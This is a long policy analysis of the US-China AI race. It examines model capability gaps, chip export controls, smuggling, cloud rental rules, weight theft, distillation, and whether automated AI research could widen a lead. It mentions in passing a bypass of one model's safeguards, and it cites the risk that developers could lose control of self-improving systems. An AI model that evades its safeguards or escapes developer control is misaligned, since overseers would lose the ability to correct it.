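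A secret state project would not appear on any leaderboard. But China has so few advanced chips that the project would probably have to take them from companies whose work outsiders can see. A slowdown at those companies would be weak evidence of such a project because it could have other causes. Z.ai, for instance, reportedly delayed its releases in November, but Tom's Hardware links the delay to tighter American rules on rented chips.

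### Why the lead may be larger

Compute is the main reason to think that test scores understate the American position. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. If both countries had equally good and efficient models, the United States could run 16 times as many copies, which matters for research, the economy and the military. But the figure is second-hand, and a count of chips on Chinese soil would miss those that Chinese developers rent abroad. The same transcript puts China's lag in capability at only six and a half months, so a large part of the American advantage in compute has not produced more capable models. The reasons depend on how well a country can keep chips and methods from a rival.

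Private AI investment in the United States was also 23 times China's in 2025, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The ratio exaggerates the difference in total spending, because much of China's money comes from the state. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* notes that state guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, complicate the comparison.

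Unreleased models could hide a larger lead. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If American companies kept a new model private for five months before release and Chinese companies for two, a public lag of seven months would mean a real lag of ten. If Chinese companies held their models back longer than American companies did, the real lag would be smaller than the public one.

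### Why the lead may be smaller

China's advantages in price and industry suggest that America's overall position is weaker than its lead in frontier models implies. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more than American ones and performed worse. By the spring of 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In the British tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far as the other two. A country with cheaper models can run more of them on the same budget. If the low prices come from efficiency rather than thin profits, that efficiency also offsets part of China's chip shortage.

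China is far ahead in some industries related to AI. It accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW. The Next Web reports that China installs robots at nine times the American rate and also leads in energy infrastructure, AI patents and research publications.

Much of this evidence measures AI capability poorly. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that many accounts of China's advantages mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Electricity, for example, helps AI development only if a country has chips to use it. China files 69.7% of the world's AI patents, but American patents receive more than half of all citations.

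Evidence on use is mixed as well. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and that ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. Low prices and free weights do not guarantee that a model will be widely used. According to CAISI, a month after its release Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss had at the same age.

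Arguments for a larger American lead and arguments for a smaller one partly concern different aims. A dominance strategy needs the most capable AI, and compute and unreleased models bear directly on who has it. Robots, prices and market share matter more to a state that wants general leadership or export customers, and on those measures China leads in some areas and trails in others. Most of the careful estimates put the American lead in capability at four to eight months.

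### Signposts

A signpost for this premise requires a government to decide in advance how large a lead is enough, and Washington does not seem to have done so. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how large the lead should be. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

The threshold also has to allow for measurement error. The choice of method alone can change the estimated lag by about three months, so one low reading would be weak evidence. Two consecutive low readings by the same method would be stronger. The thresholds below are judgements, and a government could reasonably choose others.

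| Signpost | Reading that would weaken the premise | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| First place on a broad index | A Chinese model holds it for three months | Claude Fable 5.2 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 47 (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) |
| Lag on CAISI's general tests | Under three months in two consecutive evaluations | Eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then six for GLM-5.2 (CAISI, July 2026) |
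| Lag on cyber tests | Under three months in two consecutive evaluations | Six to seven months for GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI, October 2026) |
| Ratio of American to Chinese compute | Below eight to one | About 16 to one (80,000 Hours, late 2026) |

None of these measurements is past its threshold. The lead measured by CAISI's tests fell from eight months to six. A shrinking lead would weaken the premise, but this comparison uses models from two different companies, and the change is smaller than the likely error. Both evaluations also predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The compute ratio needs the most work, because a government relying on it would want its own count, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

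## Whether chips, models and methods can be kept from a rival

A lead of four to eight months is of little use to a dominance strategist if the rival can copy the leader's work in less time. The rival can buy or make advanced chips, steal a finished model's weights, train on the model's answers, download what developers publish, or hire people who know how to do the work. Chips are the easiest of these for governments to control because they are physical goods that few companies can make.

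### The chip supply chain

An AI chip depends on companies in several countries. An American company such as Nvidia designs the processor with specialised software. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes it on silicon wafers using lithography machines, which project circuit patterns with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential equipment. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep it from idling. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold about 85% of the HBM market, and the American company Micron has the rest.

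The United States therefore controls only part of the chip supply chain and relies on its allies to deny chips to China. Washington can put legal pressure on them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

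The largest remaining gap is maintenance. Chinese chip plants run on foreign machines that would degrade and eventually fail without servicing and spare parts. The MATCH Act, which Congress was considering in August 2026, would push the Netherlands and Japan to cut off that support for controlled equipment. Their companies would lose business, since foreign toolmakers still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market, and Rhodium Group expects that China could retaliate by restricting minerals.

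### American controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the Biden administration's first chip controls, which dated from October 2022. Nvidia developed a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the limits. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

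In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the reasoning in Washington was that controlled sales of an older chip might slow China's push for independence while Nvidia's newest designs stayed off limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. The bureau would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exporters had to certify that American customers would face no delays and that total shipments to China would not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026)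 estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips.

Few chips shipped for months. In February Nvidia had a licence for a small number but had earned no revenue from it. By May the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, but Nvidia had delivered none because the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Testimony in July still described shipments as "minimal".

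Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in its third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

Many of the chips may never have reached a Chinese data centre. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

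The stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion that quarter. If those sales had covered the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of any plausible price. Either most of the stockpile came from sales outside that quarter, or one of the figures is wrong.

For much of 2026, then, Beijing limited H200 imports more tightly than Washington did. This left China with fewer advanced American chips, but Washington cannot rely on Beijing to keep refusing them as part of a strategy of denial. Chinese companies are also buying weaker chips that American rules allow. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million Nvidia graphics cards with a combined list price above $35 billion.

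American policy could loosen again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested letting Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips from Nvidia after newer designs have overtaken them, in two or three years' time.

### Smuggling

Smugglers often buy chips through a front company in a third country. The company claims it will use the chips there, then passes them to brokers who ship them to China. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so brokers can advertise, and reporters have been able to count them.

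Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how many chips had been diverted to China. It measured them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of vendors by the volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of all the AI compute in China.

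The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Drawing partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of it. Two cases also supply about nine-tenths of the alleged total in the export-side count. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though they explicitly trace only $510 million of it to China in the indictment. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it imported.

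Other evidence points to smuggling on a similar scale. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

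Even large-scale smuggling has not met Chinese demand. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would not pay so much if smugglers could easily fill their orders.

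Enforcement has also been subject to bargaining. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The suspension makes it easier for those companies to buy through subsidiaries. It was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could often rent American chips in overseas data centres. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that export law did not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

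There is no good public estimate of how much US compute China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates only the total available to all customers, about nine million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about two million of its own. If Chinese developers rented a tenth of the cloud total, they would have increased their compute by almost half.

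The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. The threshold is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. That is far too few to train a frontier model, although a company could rent smaller amounts of compute at unconnected sites to run models it already has.

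Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, so operators will have to check what their customers are running.

The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

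### How many chips China can make

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes the processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Without the most advanced foreign equipment, it has struggled to move beyond the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, while TSMC and Samsung are moving most of their capacity to 2 nanometres and below. Smaller numbers refer to newer processes, which produce chips that have more computing power and use less energy. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres is over 11 times SMIC and Huawei's total 7-nanometre capacity.

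Estimates of Huawei's future output vary widely. In Rhodium's scenarios for 2027, China makes enough processors for between 1.2 million and more than six million Ascend chips, depending on how much of its 7-nanometre capacity goes to them and how many come out usable. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines.

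These figures cover only processors, but AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States bans HBM sales to China, and Chinese chipmakers are using up their stockpiles. CXMT, China's main HBM producer, aimed to begin mass production of HBM3, an older generation, in 2026. Rhodium Group considers the plan unproven.

Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia even as its output grows. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei will make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It would then produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Making six million chips in 2027 would raise that year's figure only to about 3%. Epoch AI similarly estimates less than 4% for 2026, and thinks the figure could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

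Counts of all the compute in each country are less favourable to the United States. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. That ratio of about seven to one is less than half the 16 to one that 80,000 Hours reported, and it is below the eight-to-one threshold suggested earlier as a warning sign for the lead premise. The Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours figures may cover different periods and kinds of chip, so a government would have to work out which is right before relying on either.

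### Theft of model weights

A rival that stole a frontier model's weights would have the finished model at once. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

| Security level | Attackers that it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders |
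| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A national dominance strategy needs the fifth of RAND's security levels, because the rival is a great power and frontier model weights would be among its most valuable targets. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach that level and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

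A company can make a model harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data can leave its secure system. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second could transmit it in a little over two hours. If the company capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same theft would take about three months, giving the company much longer to notice. The cap would not stop an insider from carrying the model out on a disk.

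AI is changing how attackers try to steal model weights and how defenders protect them. Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and Rhodium Group expects China to have a model with that ability within months. Defenders can use such models to find and fix flaws first, but an attacker needs only one unprotected route to the weights.

A rival that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it, and would lack the training data, code and experimental results needed to build the next one. A rival with little compute might therefore catch up for a few months and then fall behind again unless it kept stealing newer models.

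American export law does little directly to keep model weights from a rival. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a control on exporting certain model weights, but the government never enforced it. The November 2026 rule repealed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

### Distillation

A developer can distill a rival's stronger model by sending it large numbers of questions, often through many accounts, without breaking into the rival's systems. The answers can show how the model works through a problem, writes code or uses software tools.

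In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Critics questioned Anthropic's right to complain, replying that it had trained its own models on books and web pages without permission and that distillation is common across the industry. Neither point affects whether distillation narrows the lead.

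If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), 16 million exchanges would supply 32 billion tokens. Developers train frontier models on trillions, so distillation on this scale probably could not replace the main phase of training. It could help considerably in the later phase, when developers teach a model to reason and act, but a rival would still need enough chips to train a strong base model.

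Rhodium Group lists distillation as one of the ways Chinese developers have narrowed the capability gap while the infrastructure gap widened. It warns that nobody can say how much distillation contributes without better information about who is using American models and chips.

Companies can check customers' identities, watch for suspicious patterns of questions and hide the model's reasoning, but each measure makes the product worse for honest users. Cutting off access entirely can drive those users away, as Anthropic found when a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards led to a sudden export-control shutdown that affected every user. According to Rhodium Group, the shutdown made businesses and middle-sized powers worry about depending on American models and made open-weight models more attractive.

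### Open releases and researchers who move

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it cannot recall the copies, and a government cannot stop a foreign company from running or modifying them. When an American company publishes its weights, Chinese developers get a working model and can study its design for free. Closed American models do not give them this access. The papers, code and technical reports that accompany open releases also spread methods.

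Chinese models had more than two billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, according to Rhodium Group. That was 41% of the total, compared with 31% for American models. Their availability would make it harder for Washington to control AI development worldwide even if no American secrets leaked, because a third country denied access to American models could use a Chinese one a few months behind the frontier. American security measures cannot prevent this, so Washington would have to slow China's own development or persuade Beijing to stop the publication of Chinese models.

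Researchers also carry knowledge between companies. They know which experiments failed and which small adjustments make a large training run work, much of which nobody writes down. Yao Shunyu, now Tencent's chief AI scientist, previously worked at OpenAI. Such moves are legal if people take only their skills, and California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining competitors.

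Some employees steal trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of Chinese companies. Stricter screening might catch more thefts. But American companies employ many researchers from China, and if screening drove them away, they would take their knowledge to China with them.

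Chip controls may also help the leading country keep its researchers, because researchers prefer laboratories where they can run more experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gaps in talent, models and applications all stem from its lack of compute.

### Why catching up is cheaper than leading

The first developer to reach a capability pays for all the approaches that failed. A follower knows the capability can be reached and often has a good idea of how to reach it from published papers, released models and the outputs of the leader's models. It can also use better training methods developed since then. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, uses a design change that reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% more compute.

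Researchers measure this effect as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold efficiency gain each year. Other estimates are about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) estimated a yearly gain of 16 to 60 times for developers catching up with a capability that someone else has already reached. This estimate is higher partly because it includes help that only followers receive, such as training data from stronger models.

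These estimates have very different implications for chip controls. Suppose a leader has *r* times as much compute as a follower, both spend the same share of it on their best model, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The follower can then match the leader's model after ln(*r*) / ln(*g*) years. The table gives this delay in months for the two estimates of the American advantage in compute.

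| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag if the leader has 7 times the compute | Lag if the leader has 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 21 months | 30 months |
| 6 times | 13 months | 19 months |
| 16 times | 8 months | 12 months |
| 60 times | 6 months | 8 months |

Chinese models have trailed by about four to eight months. The lower estimates of efficiency imply a much longer lag, so either catching up takes very little compute, or Chinese developers have more usable compute than the national totals suggest. They may rent compute abroad or concentrate what they have on fewer models.

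The calculation also shows diminishing returns to denying chips. If followers' efficiency improves 16-fold a year, doubling the leader's compute advantage adds only three months to the lag, compared with almost eight months if efficiency improves threefold. Measures against distillation could slow the follower's efficiency gains, so that each chip denied adds more to the lag.

### Two readings of the record

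Supporters of export controls argue that the controls bought time. Chinese developers say compute is their main constraint. Liang reportedly said that the largest American models have 800 billion active parameters (those used to process each token), while Chinese companies are limited to tens of billions. American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Huawei's newest large data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI.

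Critics argue that the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency by giving Chinese companies a guaranteed home market. Rhodium Group finds that sales by China's five largest makers of chipmaking equipment have grown by an average of 36% a year since mid-2024, while sales in China by the five largest foreign makers fell by 3% a year. The memory maker YMTC, which the Commerce Department blacklisted in 2022, recovered to take 13% of the world market for flash storage chips by early 2026. Beijing's refusal to admit most H200s also suggests that it now values independence more than faster AI progress over the next year or two.

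Both accounts can be true, because controls can deny China compute in the 2020s and leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. The early gain matters more to someone who expects superintelligence within five years, but the later disadvantage may outweigh it for someone who expects a long contest.

The critics' case depends on what China would have done without controls. Older chips offer a partial comparison, because the main American controls target advanced ones. China's share of world production of these older chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2025. The growth began long before 2022, so subsidies and domestic demand can build a chip industry without export controls. But after 2023 it sped up from about two percentage points a year to four, possibly because the controls pushed Chinese investment towards chips that companies could still make.

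Sudden changes in access to American technology would provide better evidence. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, supporters of controls would expect Chinese models to improve quickly, and critics would expect Chinese companies to buy fewer Ascend chips. If Ascend orders stayed the same, that would suggest Beijing is committed to self-sufficiency whatever Washington sells.

The rental rule will provide an earlier test. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips rented abroad, their releases should slow or fall further behind during 2027. If they keep pace, they have enough chips at home or have found other ways to get them. Z.ai's delayed releases in November fit heavy dependence, but one company's delay so soon after the rule is weak evidence.

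### Signposts

No single leak would disprove the protection premise, so a government would have to consider the signposts below together. Their thresholds are judgements, like those for the lead.

| Signpost | Reading that would weaken the premise | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model trained on Chinese chips | Outside testers place it within three months of the best American model | Best Chinese models about six months behind; compute still the main constraint, according to DeepSeek's founder |
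| Theft of frontier weights | One confirmed theft by a rival state | None publicly confirmed |
| Huawei's output of computing power | More than 10% of Nvidia's in a year | Under 4% in 2026 (Epoch AI) |
| Chinese HBM | Mass production in volumes that end the shortage | Planned for 2026 but unproven (Rhodium Group) |
| Smuggled chips | More than half of China's AI compute | About a third through 2025 (Epoch AI) |
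| Grey-market price of American chips | Falls close to the official price while controls remain | H200 servers at three times the previous year's price (CNA) |
| Allied controls | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan openly stops enforcing them | Allied companies still service machines in China (Rhodium Group) |

Theft is the hardest of these to observe, because a competent thief would hide it and the victim might keep quiet too. The absence of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that the model weights are safe. Grey-market chip prices are easier to watch and hard for a government to fake for long, but a fall in them could mean either that smuggling had become easy or that Chinese chips had become good enough to replace American ones. Both would weaken the premise, but better customs enforcement would help only against smuggling.

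## Whether a small lead would widen

The widening premise is that a small lead will soon grow by itself, because the first country to automate AI research would improve its systems faster than rivals that still depend on human researchers. If that is true, it matters less that rivals can catch up cheaply.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that full automation of AI research could set off this kind of feedback, a software intelligence explosion in which better algorithms, code and training data drive progress while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. Software matters most in the short run because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build.

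### How the feedback loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in two steps. AI systems take over research tasks, which enlarges a developer's effective workforce. That workforce then finds improvements that make the next systems more capable or cheaper to run, and the workforce grows again. The paper was published on 28 September, and its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Eth and Davidson.

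The first step could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about a working day. At that rate the chips could do the daily work of 20 million researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the figure could be as low as two million or as high as 200 million. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

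An explosion would require more than a single burst of faster research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a series of systems as recursively self-improving only if the gains continue, with each system helping build a successor that can make the next improvement with less work or a larger one with the same resources.

### What decides whether progress accelerates

Research usually gets harder as it goes on, because people find the easy improvements first. The loop accelerates only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for this. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation, in which *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour:

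d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is therefore proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

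Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging their figures gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

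These figures are uncertain. The 90% ranges for *r* are 0.7 to 2.1 in one area, 0.4 to 2.7 in another and 1.1 to 3.2 in the third, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow. If *r* were 0.7 and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about 23% longer than the one before. The average λ also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because large teams duplicate each other's work.

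Chan and colleagues point out that the data come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some of the progress that the model attributes to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case *r* would be lower during a software explosion. But *r* could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after an AI model's main training.

### Chips, people and time

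The basic model leaves out the chips researchers need to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Nobody has enough data to settle how tightly compute constrains progress. If experiments have to grow along with frontier models, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible. If small experiments can show what will work in a large model, compute is a much weaker constraint.

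A shortage of compute for experiments would make an explosion smaller but could still help the United States stay ahead. With seven to 16 times as much compute as China, American companies could run far more experiments once AI researchers were plentiful. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

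Work that only people can do is another limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would be five times as fast. Better AI could not speed it up further until it took over some of the remaining 20%.

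AI may also be good at only some kinds of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit in an apple harvest. Progress could then come in a short spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model. If AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing, efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving until someone finds a way to improve the other.

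A large training run can last three months or more, and in the calculation above the third doubling of software quality already takes less time than that. Developers can avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

An acceleration could also occur in only a few fields. AI can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. The leader could pull far ahead in software and mathematics while its advantage in other fields hardly changed.

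Researchers still disagree about whether to expect an intelligence explosion at all. David Thorstad published a sceptical analysis in 2024, and Kirk-Giannini and Davidson replied in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite both, think it is an open question whether any country could build a substantial lead.

### What happens to an eight-month lead

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and automation doubles the speed of research once. The leader automates in month 0, and the follower reaches the same point in month 8. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 16 months at the old pace. The gap in capability has doubled, but the follower is still eight calendar months behind, because its research now runs at double speed too and can cover the same progress in eight months.

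If progress keeps accelerating, the gap in capability grows further. With the figures from Chan and colleagues, the leader's software doubles in quality about twice by month 8 and about seven times by month 16. The follower's software has doubled only about twice by month 16, so the leader's is about 32 times (2⁵) as good. The calendar lag is still eight months, because a follower on the same path reaches every level eight months after the leader.

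The calendar lag grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader to get through the same stages, most obviously because it has fewer chips. If automation made the leader's research twice as fast but the follower's only 1.5 times as fast, the lag would grow by three months every year once the follower had automated.

| Scenario | Capability gap in month 8 | Capability gap in month 16 | Calendar lag in month 16 |
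|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed doubles once for both | 16 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| Research keeps accelerating for both | 9 months | 22 months | 8 months |
| Speed doubles for the leader but rises by half for the follower | 16 months | 20 months | 10 months |

The capability gaps are in months of progress at the old pace. In the second scenario, the gap starts smaller because research begins at the old pace and speeds up gradually.

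Advocates of dominance can fairly reply that the capability gap matters more than the calendar lag. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies or states with similar technical skill could end up with very different capabilities. But the leader would have only limited time to use its advantage. Software cannot improve for ever on a fixed number of chips, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to those limits as one of the main influences on the size of an explosion. If the leader reached the limit in month 16, a follower on the same path would reach it in month 24, and the software gap would close.

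The follower might also copy the leader's work instead of repeating it. By month 16 in the accelerating scenario, stealing the leader's software would close a 32-fold gap at once. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, would be harder if the leader kept its best models for its own research. But a company that stops selling its best models gives up revenue that could pay for more chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion could leave no country with the lead, because developers would be more likely to lose control of their systems.

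### Evidence from 2026

AI systems now do much of the routine work at American AI companies. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic staff at first wrote their own code, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that could write entire files. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

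Anthropic's index of research automation covers more than code. The share of research and development that Claude led, with only high-level human supervision, rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index is hard for outsiders to trust. The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast research advances. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

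OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. The median researcher's daily spending on it rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes. The chart doesn't measure the value of what the AI produced.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, on which making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. If the return to research is 1, that acceleration requires each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

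Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They think fourfold is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

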